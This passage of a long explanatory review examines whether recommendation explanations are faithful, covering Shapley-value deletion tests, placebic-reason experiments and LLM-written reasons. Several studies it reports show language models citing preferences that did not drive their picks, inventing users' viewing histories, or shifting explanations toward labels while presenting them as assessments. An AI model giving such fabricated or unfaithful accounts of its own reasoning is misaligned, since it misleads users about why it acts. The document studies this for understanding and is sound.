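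A stable explanation can still be unfaithful. A template that always read "Recommended because it suits your taste" would score a perfect 1 without revealing why the item was recommended. If the altered history changes how the recommender computes its score, a faithful explanation should change too. RobustExplain compares the explanations only with each other, so it can't distinguish a justified change from an arbitrary one.

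### When the language model chooses the item

If a language model both picks the item and writes the reason, researchers can apply the deletion test directly, because the user's preferences are in the prompt. *Leveraging LLMs for Explainable Recommender Systems* (Silva, 2025), a master's thesis by the lead researcher of the ChatGPT study described earlier, applied the test to films, songs and books. The film data came from the ChatGPT study's participants, each with three liked and three disliked films. Silva added 100 Spotify playlists and 100 readers from an online book community, and asked four language models for two items each user would like and two they wouldn't. Silva then asked for the reason behind each pick in a separate request.

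To avoid the problem of two films carrying the same evidence, Silva ran the recommendation request with every possible subset of a user's preferences. With six films this means 64 subsets, including the full list and the empty one. For each film, Silva calculated its *Shapley value*, a measure from game theory that divides the credit for a result among those who contributed to it:

value of film *i* = (1/*n*) × sum over subsets *S* without *i* of [*f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*)] / (number of subsets without *i* that have the same size as *S*)

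Here *n* is the number of films in the user's list, and *f* is 1 if the model recommends the title in question and 0 if it doesn't. Each term is a deletion test that compares the result with and without film *i*. For example, a user has only *Gravity* and *Interstellar* in their history, and either film alone is enough for the model to recommend *The Martian*. Adding *Interstellar* to an empty list changes the result from 0 to 1, but adding it to a list with *Gravity* changes nothing. Its value is (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5, and *Gravity* has the same value. Deleting just one film from the full list would have given each a value of zero.

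Silva counted a preference as important if its value was above 0.1, then compared the important ones with those the written reason cited. *Precision* is the share of cited items that were important, and *recall* is the share of important items that the reason cited. These are the averages for items that the models thought the user would like, with precision first:

| Language model | Films | Songs | Books |
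|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.72 / 0.77 | 0.66 / 0.66 | 0.28 / 0.19 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.72 / 0.70 | 0.63 / 0.64 | 0.28 / 0.20 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.61 / 0.67 | 0.80 / 0.56 | 0.49 / 0.28 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.66 / 0.69 | 0.58 / 0.39 | 0.24 / 0.13 |

In film recommendations, about two thirds of the cited titles mattered to the choice, but in GPT-4o's book recommendations only about a quarter did. Silva considers GPT-4o the most faithful of the four models, though Mixtral did better on the book recommendations. Silva suggests that the models may have less information about books than about films, but the thesis doesn't test this.

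One of Mixtral's recommendations shows why even the better figures need caution. It picked *The Godfather* and gave as its reasons the user's liking for *Terminator 2* and *Charlie's Angels* and their dislike of three horror films. The Shapley values were:

| Film in the user's list | Shapley value | Cited in the reason? |
|---|---|---|
| *Thelma & Louise* (liked) | 0.450 | No |
| *Scary Movie* (disliked) | 0.433 | Yes |
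| *Scream* (disliked) | 0.383 | Yes |
| *Friday the 13th* (disliked) | 0.133 | Yes |
| *Charlie's Angels* (liked) | −0.150 | Yes |
| *Terminator 2* (liked) | −0.250 | Yes |

The reason left out the film that counted most. It also cited two action films that, on average, made Mixtral less likely to recommend *The Godfather*. Yet its precision was 0.6 and its recall 0.75, close to the averages for films. Four of the six titles counted as important, so citing titles at random would give an expected precision of about 0.67.

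Silva therefore added a stricter measure. GPT-4o ranked the user's items by how much weight the written reason seemed to give them. The score is the sum of the top three items' Shapley values, with the second counting half and the third a third. For *The Godfather* this gave −0.25 − 0.15/2 + 0.433/3, or about −0.18. Silva treats scores below 0.5 as a sign that a reason is unfaithful, a threshold chosen after looking at the results. For books, at least three quarters of each model's reasons scored below 0.5.

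Much stronger models have since replaced the four tested in the thesis, so its figures can't be assumed to apply to current services. The thesis also used separate requests for the recommendation and the reason, which meant the model was justifying a title supplied by the prompt. A model that deliberates before choosing might give more accurate reasons. Still, the thesis provides direct evidence that a language model can recommend an item and then cite preferences that had little or no influence on its choice.

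### Influences that the reason leaves out

Part of the real basis for a recommendation may lie outside the user's history. A language model is trained on far more text about famous films than obscure ones, and may recommend the famous ones to almost anybody. In the earlier experiment with ChatGPT, Silva found that the model recommended films with high IMDb ratings more often (rank correlation 0.47) and tended to warn users off films with low ratings (−0.27). Films drawn at random showed no such pattern. This is limited evidence that popularity influenced the choices, because IMDb ratings measure how much people like a film, which is only a rough guide to how many have seen it.

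It doesn't show whether the written reasons concealed that influence. Silva's examples include two personalised reasons that cite a film's wide acclaim, but a reason can mention acclaim as a merit of the film without disclosing that the model would have recommended it to anyone. We can check this with the Shapley values, which for any title add up to *f* for the full list minus *f* for the empty list. In the example of *The Godfather* they add up to 1, so Mixtral did not recommend the film when given no preferences. If a model recommends the same title with a full list and an empty one, the values add up to zero, and a reason that credits the user's love of *Thelma & Louise* would deserve suspicion.

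Researchers can detect a hidden influence more easily when they introduce it themselves. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) studied language models that judge which of two summaries of a document is better and explain why. One summary came from a language model and the other from an older kind of program. The judges saw the pair without labels, with correct labels, with the labels swapped, or with a badge that looked credible but carried no information. The summaries stayed the same, so any change in the verdict or explanation had to come from the labels or random variation.

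The researchers found substantial shifts towards the labels and badges. When the verdict did not change, they also measured whether the explanation still moved towards what the swapped label would suggest. Such an explanation follows the label but reads as an assessment of the text. The researchers reduced the problem markedly by making the judge write down its evidence for each criterion, with quotations, and locking those notes before it gave any scores. Judging summaries differs from recommending films, but product listings are full of similar cues, such as "bestseller" badges. A recommender built on a language model could be swayed by a badge and then attribute its recommendation to the user's taste.

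### What language models can explain about their own answers

Evidence on recent models is better outside recommendation, and some of it is encouraging. Mayne and colleagues applied their prediction test to 18 language models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each question asked for a choice between two options, such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will resign, or which group a self-driving car should spare. The test used 7,000 pairs of questions, and five other language models made the predictions.

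Every model's explanations raised the accuracy of the predictions, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, or between 11% and 36.5% of the possible improvement. To test whether the explanations helped only by supplying general knowledge about heart disease, the researchers substituted explanations from other models that had given the same answer. These helped less, even when they came from a stronger model. A model's explanation of its own answer therefore seems to contain some information about that answer that another model can't supply.

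But most of the prediction errors remained even with the explanations, and in roughly 5 to 15% of cases the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, although its stated principle implied that it would continue again.

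Across their data, Mayne and colleagues found little sign that misleading explanations mainly concealed social bias, though the model may have been hiding a preference about gender in this question. When models predicted income, for instance, their explanations were more likely to mislead if the two people differed in education or occupation, while differences in sex, race or age had almost no effect. The researchers conclude that the models mostly have trouble describing how they use the most relevant facts. The same difficulty could affect recommendations, where taste in films is harder to describe than education. But a recommender chooses from thousands of items, so we can't estimate from these results how often its reasons would mislead.

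*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) used a different kind of test. Each model labelled a film review as positive or negative, then edited the review as little as possible so that it would give the opposite label. The model then received the edited review as a new question. If the label flipped, the model had correctly identified something that its decision depended on. In a second task, the models judged whether one sentence followed from another. Across ten models with between 1 billion and just over 70 billion parameters, the success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size.

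Mayne and colleagues saw a similar trend in one family of openly available models, Qwen 3, and a weaker one in another, but none among the commercial models. Size may help only up to a point. In an older study that used the same kind of editing test, *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) write that smaller models tended to succeed more often, but in two of their sets of results the larger Llama and Gemma models did far better than the smaller ones. The models they tested were especially poor at arithmetic. Asked to alter a word problem so that the answer would be 25, Llama 3.1 70B produced a problem whose correct answer was 22, then solved it as 26.

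That study also shows why the editing test needs a fresh session. When the earlier request was still in the conversation, the models' answers to the altered arithmetic problems matched the target much more often, even though the request should not have affected the solution. A chatbot that confirms its own explanation in the same conversation may just be staying consistent with what it has already written.

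Better instructions don't necessarily help either. Kalyvas and colleagues told the model to identify the key evidence for its label before making the edit. The resulting edits were smaller and fell more often in passages that people had marked as important, so a reader would probably have found them more convincing. But they were less faithful, because they flipped the model's label less often than edits made without this instruction. The researchers suggest that the instruction pushed the models towards words that look like evidence, whether or not the models' decisions depended on those words.

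Prompts for recommendations often give instructions like the one in RobustExplain, which told the model to focus on connecting the user's preferences to the item's characteristics. A model can follow that instruction even when the item was recommended for some other reason. A designer who rewrites such a prompt to get more specific and persuasive reasons would have to repeat the deletion test with the new wording, because the new reasons could be further from the real basis than the old ones.

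## Experiments with empty and template reasons

A reason that fails the deletion test can mislead only people who respond to it, whether to its content or just to its presence. Researchers can separate these two effects with a *placebic reason* (from "placebo"), which has the form of a reason ("because ...") but carries no information. If people accept a recommendation as readily with a placebic reason as with an informative one, the information probably isn't what persuaded them.

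Most experiments of this kind use text that people wrote in advance or that a program produced by filling in a template. Everyone in a group then reads nearly the same words, which is hard to arrange when a language model writes a new text for each person.

### A request at the copying machine

The idea comes from an experiment on strangers in a library. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, suspected that people often respond to the familiar shape of a request without attending to its meaning. A researcher approached people at a copying machine and asked to use it first. Some people heard only the request. Others heard an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") or a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The news site Silicon Canals gives the share who agreed:

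| Reason | Small favour | Large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| Empty | 93% | 24% |
| Real | 94% | 42% |

For a small favour the empty reason worked as well as the real one. For a large favour it made no difference at all.

The groups were small, however. If the 120 people were spread evenly over the six combinations, each had twenty people, and the margin of error on the 33-point gap between no reason and an empty one was roughly

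1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 20 + 0.93 × 0.07 / 20) ≈ 0.24

or 24 points either way. The empty reason probably did help with small favours, but the true effect could have been anywhere from about 9 points to 57. By the same formula, the 18-point gap between the real and the empty reason for large favours has a margin of about 29 points. People often take this gap to mean that we start weighing reasons once a favour costs us something, but chance could have produced it.

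The size of the favour also depended on how many pages the person at the machine had. The researcher had either five or twenty pages to copy, and the favour counted as small if the other person had more. People with many pages were therefore more likely to be in the small-favour group, and they may have differed from people with few pages in other ways, such as how long they expected to be there.

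*Say the magic word?* (2024), a post on the statistics blog StatsChat, points out another problem. Both reasons began with "because", so the experiment can't show whether people responded to that supposed magic word or to being offered a reason.

The result has been far more influential than this evidence warrants. Another statistics blog post, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), counts 1,514 citations, including 55 from 2023, many of them unsceptical. Its search for replications found Folkes (1985), who ran four studies on whether people process what others say consciously or automatically. So psychologists were already treating Langer's interpretation as an open question seven years after the original experiment.

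Even if the copying-machine result is solid, it might not carry over to recommenders. Refusing someone in person who has just given a reason is awkward, but a user can scroll past a recommendation for *The Martian* without offending anyone.

### A meal plan for an imaginary mother

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, adapted the small favour to a phone app that recommends meals. In their Munich lab, they randomly divided 30 people with a background in IT into three groups of ten. Each participant planned a day's meals for an imaginary 47-year-old nurse and mother who wanted to lose 4 to 6 kilograms in three months. Salad was her least favourite food, and she preferred to eat something else if this didn't affect the result too much. At lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives.

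One group saw no reasons. The second saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The third read that the algorithm used the mother's age, weight and height to work out her calorie needs and other values, and saw how certain the system was of its recommendation. The participants then rated statements on a five-point scale. The table shows how many of the ten people in each group agreed or strongly agreed.

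| Statement (shortened) | No reason | Placebic reason | "Real" reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| I trust the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| The app and its algorithm are trustworthy | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| The information is believable | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| The algorithm helps me to achieve my goals | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| I understood how the algorithm processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |

Eiband and colleagues conclude that placebic reasons may produce similar levels of trust to real ones. The two groups given reasons look much closer to each other than to the group given none, but they are not identical. The median answer to the first statement was 3 with no reason, 4 with a placebic reason and 5 with a "real" one. Six people strongly agreed with the statement in the "real" group, compared with three in the placebic group.

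The most worrying result is in the last row, where eight of the ten people who read the placebic reasons felt they understood how the algorithm worked, although the reasons contained almost no information about it. The high ratings that Vig and colleagues reported for tag-based reasons on MovieLens, described earlier, measured the same kind of feeling.

The experiment also recorded whether participants picked the salad. Nobody in the group without reasons picked it, and all ten explained that the mother disliked it. Four people in each of the other groups did. The four who had read placebic reasons said they wanted the best result for the mother and gave the algorithm's recommendation more weight than her tastes. The four who had read the "real" reasons cited the system's high certainty.

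A gap of none against four is weaker evidence than it seems. If four of these twenty people would have picked the salad whatever they read, and only chance decided which group they joined, all four would end up in the same group about 9% of the time. The researchers ran no significance tests because the groups were so small, and they present their results as a tendency.

The placebic reasons weren't completely empty either. At the meal choice, participants read that the recommended meal would give the best result, since the algorithm had calculated it. The mention of the algorithm is empty, but the promised result is a claim about the meal, and it mattered because the mother was willing to eat salad if the alternatives would hold back her diet. Three participants who rejected the salad said they had considered this claim. So the four who picked it may have been responding to the claim too,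 which would be more sensible than complying with a bare "because". A cleaner test would have made the same claim to all three groups and varied only what followed "since".

The "real" reasons, which mentioned calorie needs and certainty, described an algorithm that didn't exist. The app was a mock-up with no working recommender, and the researchers had chosen the salad as the recommended lunch in advance. None of the reasons was therefore faithful in the sense used earlier. People who read either vague or detailed text reported more trust than people who read neither, but the experiment can't show whether users respond differently to a reason that matches the real basis of a recommendation.

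The stakes were also low, since participants were choosing for a fictional person and no one would eat the salad. The researchers used a fictional person to keep participants' own food preferences from interfering. They suggest testing decisions with higher stakes, such as medical ones.

Their most useful proposal is to add a group that receives placebic reasons, so that researchers can measure what the information in a reason contributes. If an experiment compares an informative reason only with no reason, any gain in trust could come from the mere presence of text.

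### Maths exercises with a working recommender

Ooge, Kato and Verbert took up that proposal in *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*. They tested a working recommender on 37 pupils aged 13 to 18 who used Wiski, a website with more than 1,000 multiple-choice maths exercises. The site gives every pupil and exercise a score. When a pupil solves an exercise, the pupil's score rises and the exercise's score falls.

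To recommend exercises, the program adds 50 points to the pupil's score, so that the exercises will be slightly challenging, and finds the seven exercises closest to that figure. A hypothetical pupil with a score of 1,200 would get seven candidates near 1,250. The program then estimates how many attempts the pupil would need for each candidate, using a weighted average of the attempts similar pupils needed. It recommends the three candidates with the lowest estimates.

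After each of five exercises, the pupils saw three new recommendations. Twelve pupils also saw real reasons: a statement that the exercise matched their level, an estimate of how many attempts they would need, and a chart of how many their peers had needed. These reasons left out the extra 50 points but otherwise matched what the program used. Another twelve read only that the exercise "is recommended because this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated". The remaining thirteen saw no reason.

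The pupils then answered questions about several aspects of trust on a seven-point scale. "Yes" in the table means that the pupils with real reasons gave higher ratings, by a margin that chance would produce less than 5% of the time if the reasons had no effect.

| Measure | Real reason above no reason? | Real reason above placebic reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Yes | Yes |
| Benevolence | Yes | No |
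| Integrity | No | No |
| Trusting beliefs (the three above combined) | Yes | Yes |
| Perceived transparency | Yes | Yes |
| Intention to return | No | No |
| Overall trust (trusting beliefs, intention to return and transparency combined) | Yes | Yes |
| Trust, asked as a single question | No | No |

Placebic reasons did not raise any of these ratings significantly above those of the group given no reason. The group given placebic reasons even had the lowest median scores for competence and integrity, although these differences could easily be due to chance. Ooge and colleagues therefore advise against Eiband and colleagues' suggestion that a service could show placebic reasons as placeholders until it knows enough about a new user to give real ones.

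This suggests that pupils can tell a real reason from an empty one, and some clearly could. One complained that Wiski "just says calculated by the algorithm". But another wrote that the algorithm had recommended the exercise and "thus I trust the algorithm", and two pupils who had received no reasons at all believed that the site had explained its recommendations.

The "yes" results are also fragile. With sixteen comparisons in the table, we would expect 16 × 0.05 = 0.8 of them to pass the threshold by chance even if the reasons had no effect. Only one, the difference in perceived transparency between real reasons and none, would remain significant after the usual strict correction for multiple tests. That difference is unsurprising, since only one of those groups had seen an explanation. Perceived transparency also counts towards the overall trust score, so some of the apparent gain in trust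 may just reflect pupils reporting that they had seen an explanation. The groups didn't differ significantly when asked directly whether they trusted the recommendations.

The site also recorded whether pupils solved a recommended exercise next or went back to the list to choose their own. Pupils given no reason accepted fewer recommendations than pupils given real reasons (p = 0.007, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance) or placebic ones (p = 0.039). So the placebic reason seems to have increased reliance without increasing the trust pupils stated in the questionnaire.

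Ooge and colleagues note that the full list labels each exercise as easy, average or hard, and that pupils who received no reason may have gone there because these labels served as a kind of explanation. If so, some pupils may have followed the placebic reason, even though it didn't impress them, because it satisfied their curiosity just enough to stop them from looking for information that would have helped them. Some pupils also had less need to choose carefully, because their teachers had told them to practise a particular topic and any exercise on it would do.

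We can't call this extra reliance misplaced, because the same working program made the recommendations in every group, and the pupils were about equally satisfied with the level of the exercises. To find out whether a reason leads people to poor choices, researchers have to measure how well the chosen items suit the people who chose them.

### Wanting to try something and liking it afterwards

Research on films and music had raised this problem long before anyone tested placebic reasons on recommenders. *Do Social Explanations Work?* (Sharma and Cosley, 2013) describes two earlier studies. Herlocker and colleagues (2000) compared 21 ways of explaining film recommendations by asking people how likely they were to see the film. A chart of similar users' ratings of the film was the most persuasive. Bilgic and Mooney (2005) argued that this was the wrong test because a recommender should help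 people judge how much they will like an item, not simply promote it. They compared the ratings people gave from the explanation alone with the ratings they gave after trying the item. Explanations that persuaded people to try an item were a poor guide to its quality.

The average difference between such pairs of ratings and the correlation between them can lead to different conclusions. In an invented example, a user who has read only the reasons gives three films 5, 4 and 3 stars, then watches them and gives 3, 4 and 5. The average difference is zero, so the reasons didn't inflate the user's expectations overall. But the user expected the reverse of the order they ended up with, and the correlation is −1. An explanation that helps people choose needs both an average difference near zero and a high correlation.

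Sharma and Cosley ran a similar comparison with 237 people at an American university. They looked up which musical artists each participant's Facebook friends liked, and asked the participant to pick at least 30 they didn't know. Each artist then appeared with a photo and one of five template reasons, such as "7 of your friends like this". Participants rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to check out the artist. At least three days later, 175 of them returned to hear a random selection of these artists. They listened to three songs by each and rated how much they liked them, without seeing the reasons again.

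| Template reason | Average likelihood of checking out | Average rating after listening |
|---|---|---|
| Name of a random friend who likes the artist | 2.08 | 4.57 |
| Number of friends who like the artist | 2.12 | 4.14 |
| Number of all Facebook users who like the artist | 2.36 | 4.86 |
| Name of a close friend who likes the artist | 2.52 | 4.57 |
| Close friend's name and number of friends | 2.71 | 4.63 |

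People were significantly more willing to try an artist when they saw a close friend's name along with the number of friends than when they saw the number alone or a random friend's name. The effect was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. After people listened to the artist, the differences between the reasons were no longer significant.

The close-friend reasons may also have had an unfair advantage. The program could show them only for artists that a close friend really liked, and these artists may have differed from the rest. For instance, they may have had more appealing names or photos, which several participants said influenced them.

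The correlation between the two ratings was 0.17, after adjusting for some people giving higher ratings than others. How keen people were to try an artist therefore accounts for only about 3% (0.17 squared) of the variation in how much they liked the music. The correlation is weak partly because of the questions themselves. Someone who expects to enjoy a band but has no time to look it up would give a low score on the first question. It's also hard to guess how an unknown band sounds from a photo and a friend's name. Still, a service that judged its reasons by how many people clicked would learn little about whether they liked the music.

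All the template reasons were factual, but they weren't equally faithful. An artist could appear in the experiment only if a friend liked it, so "7 of your friends like this" was close to the real basis. The total number of Facebook fans played no part in the selection. Yet reasons that gave this total scored slightly higher on average than those that gave the number of friends, both before and after listening. The researchers don't report a significant difference between the two, but there is no sign that participants preferred the more faithful reason.

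A reason could also put people off. One participant ruled out artists solely because of which friend liked them, and admitted that this might have been a mistake. Another lost interest in an artist because the friend was a younger boy from school "who thinks he is cool". Readers can hold a reason against the recommendation once it contains information, whereas in the copying machine experiment a reason either helped or did nothing.

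The two researchers also tried to separate the influence of the reason from people's existing inclinations. They modelled the likelihood ratings as a mixture of two patterns:

*h*(*x*) = *a* × *f*(*x*) + (1 − *a*) × *g*(*x*)

Here *h*(*x*) is how often people give the rating *x*. The first pattern, *f*, describes how they would rate artists by inclination alone, with many ratings near zero and few high ones. The second, *g*, describes the influence of the reason, which follows a bell curve around some middle value. The weight *a*, the share due to inclination, was 0.69 for all ratings together, 0.74 for the number of friends, and 0.61 for the close friend's name with the number.

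Every artist in the experiment came with a reason, so the researchers never observed how people rate artists without one. They estimated that reasons account for 31% of the decision by assuming that low ratings mostly reflect inclination and that the bump in the middle reflects the reason, then measuring the size of the bump. Some of those middling ratings may have come from people who just liked the photo, so the experiment can't support the 31% figure. Without ratings for artists with no reason, the experiment also can't test whether having a reason is better than having none, though it can compare one reason with another.

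### Bogus reasons at the Eurovision Song Contest

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, did include a group with no reasons, and their results are the main counterexample to the idea that any reason will do. They tested "bogus explanations", which are plausible but not faithful. ChatGPT wrote these explanations, but the experiment belongs with the placebic ones because the researchers made sure the texts contained no information about the prediction.

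The 80 participants each saw ten old Eurovision Song Contest entries and had to say whether each song had come first or last. They could read the lyrics and hear a 20-second clip. They then saw predictions supposedly from an AI called "ABBA-cadabra" and could change their answers. A program that used no AI generated the predictions from each participant's own answers. It contradicted about half of those answers and was right about exactly half of the songs, which is no better than chance.

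Half the participants also received a reason for each prediction. To produce these reasons, the researchers picked a random line from the lyrics, told ChatGPT that this line had influenced the prediction most, and asked for an explanation. ChatGPT wrote, for example, that an Austrian song would win because a line about thinking it was already too late suggested "determination and perseverance in the face of adversity". In the same text, it praised the singer's emotive delivery, although participants had read that the AI knew only the artist's name, the country and the lyrics.

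The mere presence of a reason did not appear to increase reliance on the AI. Of the 40 people given bogus reasons, 7 switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with 10 of the 40 given no reasons. On average, both groups followed the AI on only 8% of the songs where it contradicted them. The group with reasons was also more sceptical about whether the AI could predict the next winner.

But the same group gave slightly higher ratings on a trust questionnaire. On a scale from −2 to 2, the median was −0.22 with bogus reasons and −0.55 without them. This difference is in the opposite direction from the participants' behaviour, but it could be chance because only 31 people completed this optional part.

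This is weak evidence against the earlier findings, because the difference between 7 and 10 could easily be due to chance. If 17 people who were going to switch anyway had been randomly divided between two groups of 40, a split at least this uneven would occur more than half the time. The group with reasons had also done better before seeing any predictions, with 70% correct against 63%, and had taken longer to answer. Three of its members knew several of the songs and one knew all the winners, so they had less need of advice.

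The order of events probably mattered more. Participants committed to an answer before the AI gave its own, and Spillner and colleagues suggest that this may have made them reluctant to change their minds. So few people in either group followed the advice that an experiment of this size had little chance of detecting whether the reasons made a difference. People usually see a streaming service's recommendation and the reason for it before they have decided anything, as participants in the salad experiment did.

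The experiment shows that a plausible reason doesn't automatically change people's minds, but it gives little support to the idea that bogus reasons make people more careful. Of the 23 people who answered a question about the reasons, ten called them plausible to some degree, five more found them plausible but thought the AI had too little information, and only two called them implausible. No participant pointed out that some texts described things the AI couldn't have heard.

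### How far the mere presence of a reason goes

Studies in the wider research on AI and trust often contradict each other. *Explaining the Unexplainable* (Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which misleading reasons raised both trust and agreement. It also cites some studies that found no significant link between explanations and trust, and others in which even random or placebic explanations increased trust. Ooge and colleagues mention an experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which placebic explanations made an image recognition system seem less accurate. Spillner and colleagues describe work by Lai and Tan in which people trusted a system more when it displayed its accuracy, even if the figure was only 50%.

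Combining many studies would help only if enough of them had compared the right groups. Nunes and Jannach reviewed 217 studies but classified only 22 mainly as evaluations of explanations. Far more proposed a new technique (101) or described a tool (89). They searched for studies in August 2016, so their review also doesn't cover the later experiments with the nutrition app and the maths website.

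Sadeghi and colleagues suggest that much of the disagreement depends on how easily users can judge the system's output for themselves. Anyone can see whether an image recogniser has mistaken a cat for a dog, so an empty explanation adds little and may just draw attention to the mistake. But users can't tell from a photo of a salad whether it will help someone lose weight, so an explanation has more room to influence their decision. This fits the results above reasonably well, though it is an explanation after the fact. Recommendations of unfamiliar films and books are also hard to judge until users have spent some time on them.

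The results also depend on how researchers measure trust. Placebic reasons went along with higher stated trust and more acceptance in the nutrition app, but only with more acceptance on the maths website. The bogus reasons about Eurovision songs went along only with slightly higher stated trust. The groups had between 10 and 40 people, so some of this variation is bound to be noise. Still, the results contradict the idea that any reason makes people both trust a system more and follow its advice more often.

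The maths website experiment, and to a lesser extent the nutrition app experiment, support the narrower claim that an empty reason can make people more likely to accept a recommendation when the choice is easy and low-stakes. Most choices on a streaming service or in an online shop are like this. The evidence that empty reasons raise stated trust is weaker and comes mainly from thirty people with IT backgrounds using a mock-up. When researchers compared placebic reasons with an account of a working recommender, the real account scored higher on several measures of trust, so content seems to matter to at least some readers.

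When a language model recommends *The Martian*, its reasons usually name the user's favourite films and describe the plot. These details give readers more to find convincing or disagree with than an empty reason such as "this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated".

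## Experiments with reasons written by language models

A reason written by a language model can be convincing even if its details are false. A model that knows nothing about a user can still write that they love space films. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Kathrin Wardatzky and colleagues compared reasons like this with a short, true account of how the recommender found a film.

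### An invented history against the true path

Their recommender uses a knowledge graph, which is a network whose points are users, films, actors, genres and so on, and whose links record facts such as who watched what. The program starts at the user and follows links until it reaches a film to recommend, and it keeps a record of the path. One path ran from a user to *Interstellar*, which the user had watched, then to the genre "drama film", and from there to *Dark Water*. A faithful reason is easy to write from this record: the user watched *Interstellar*, which is a drama, and *Dark Water* is a drama too. (The record doesn't explain why the program chose this path over others, which depends on numbers it learned in training.)

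The researchers wrote 18 prompts for a single language model, gpt-oss 120b. Every prompt named the recommended film and asked for at most one paragraph. The prompts differed in whether they included

- a note on how much the user knew about recommenders,
- up to 20 films from the user's history, with synopses,
- the path through the graph, usually with a description of how the recommender works,
- a statement that the goal was to make the system more transparent to the user.

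Two of the researchers read ten texts generated from each prompt. When the prompt contained nothing about the user's tastes, the texts contained an invented viewing history or favourite genre. The same happened with a larger and a smaller model. When the prompt included the path, which was the real basis for the recommendation, the texts gave it as the reason and left out the viewing history, even if the prompt contained both.

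For the experiment with people, the researchers chose five of the prompts and took twenty texts from each. They split the 216 participants into five groups of 42 to 45, one for each prompt. Each participant read eight texts and rated six statements about each from 1 to 5. The statements covered satisfaction, transparency, understanding why the film appeared, wanting to watch it, spotting wrong recommendations, and the quality of the recommendation. None of them mentioned trust. The table gives the participants' averages over all six statements and those of 14 language models that rated texts on the same statements.

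| What the prompt contained besides the film | Average from people | Average from language models |
|---|---|---|
| Lay reader, goal of transparency | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| Lay reader, goal of transparency, viewing history | 3.57 | 3.54 |
| Lay reader, viewing history | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| Viewing history | 3.49 | 3.58 |
| The path through the graph | 3.12 | 2.61 |

People rated highest the texts written by a model that had no information about the user or the recommender, so any claims in them about the user's tastes or how the system worked were made up. People rated the true path lowest, half a point below those texts.

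The gap is probably too large to be due to chance, but the significance test overstates the certainty because it treats all the ratings as independent, even though each participant gave 48 of them. The other four averages are within 0.14 of each other, so their order may well be due to chance.

The true texts were also the shortest from any of the 18 prompts, averaging about 28 words in a single sentence, so their low ratings don't show that people prefer plausible inventions to the truth. The prompt with the longest texts, which the researchers didn't test on people, produced about 150 words in four sentences. Longer texts received higher ratings (rank correlation 0.46), and so did texts that were harder to read. The correlation with length doesn't establish that length raised the ratings, because a fifth of the texts were the short, true ones with low ratings, and they would produce some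 correlation even if readers cared only about content. Testing whether truth affects ratings would require a true text as long and detailed as the invented ones.

The true reason may also have been unconvincing. "You watched a drama, and this is a drama" is a poor argument for recommending *Dark Water*, a ghost story, to someone who enjoyed *Interstellar*. Participants who gave such a sentence a low rating may have been judging the recommender accurately. Invented reasons are a problem for users because they hide how weak the match is, but low ratings for true reasons need not mean that users dislike honesty.

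Another limitation is that participants rated recommendations made for somebody else. A user who is told that they like ghost stories knows whether this is true, but a stranger has to trust the claim. The researchers acknowledge that people might notice false statements more easily in their own recommendations. Because every group read some kind of reason, the experiment also can't show whether the invented reasons did better than no reason at all.

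The first two rows of the table offer a cleaner comparison. They exclude the short path texts, and their prompts differed only in whether the model received the user's real viewing history. The history made no visible difference (3.57 with it, 3.63 without), so these readers didn't reward texts for drawing on a real history.

More worryingly, of the six statements, participants agreed most with the statement that the text would help them identify wrong recommendations. It averaged 3.78 across all groups, although four of the five groups read texts by a model that had no information about how the recommender worked. But participants' answers also varied most on this statement, and Wardatzky and colleagues suggest that it is hard to judge on another user's behalf.

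### When a language model does the judging

The researchers included 14 language models in the table to see whether models could replace people in early tests of such texts. Like people, the models put the true path last, but by a wider margin. A developer who chose a prompt by the models' scores alone would discard the true reason before any user saw it.

In *How Prompting Shapes LLM-Generated Explanations for Recommender Systems*, Oshchepkov and Tommasel relied on this kind of scoring, with no human participants, and their results show how badly it can go wrong. They compared a fixed template with four prompts: a minimal one, one with details about the user, one that asked the model to reason first, and one that asked it to write like a critic for a personalised newsletter. They tested all five on three recommenders, one of which simply recommended the most popular items.

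For that recommender, the template's explanation that the item was popular was true. GPT-4.1-mini rated the music template 1.97 out of 5 for persuasiveness and 1.01 for transparency, almost the lowest possible score. In the critic's version, the language model had the listener's profile and recent listening, and it linked the same tracks to the listener's taste. Those texts scored 4.36 for persuasiveness and 3.40 for transparency, although the recommender had not used the listener's taste to select the tracks.

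The scoring model received the user's profile, the item and the text, but apparently not the method that had picked the item, so it could judge only whether a text sounded like an explanation of how the item was picked. Its "accuracy" score has the same weakness because it measured agreement with the user's known preferences. The template scored 2.76 on this measure and the critic's version 4.62. GPT-4.1-mini had also written the texts it was scoring, and Wardatzky and colleagues cite research in which language models favoured answers from their own family of models.

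Oshchepkov and Tommasel conclude that language models can make recommendations look personal when they aren't. This finding is about the texts and doesn't establish whether users would believe them. For example, someone who reads that a chart hit suits their love of obscure folk music might not be convinced.

### Readers who know their own taste

In the experiment at Mons, people judged recommendations made for them. Of the 440 people who had given Manderlier and colleagues their film ratings, 326 returned for the second part. Each received three recommendations with a synopsis. One group saw only these, while the other three also saw a reason that the language model had written based on the taste types and weights, the user's highly rated films, or both.

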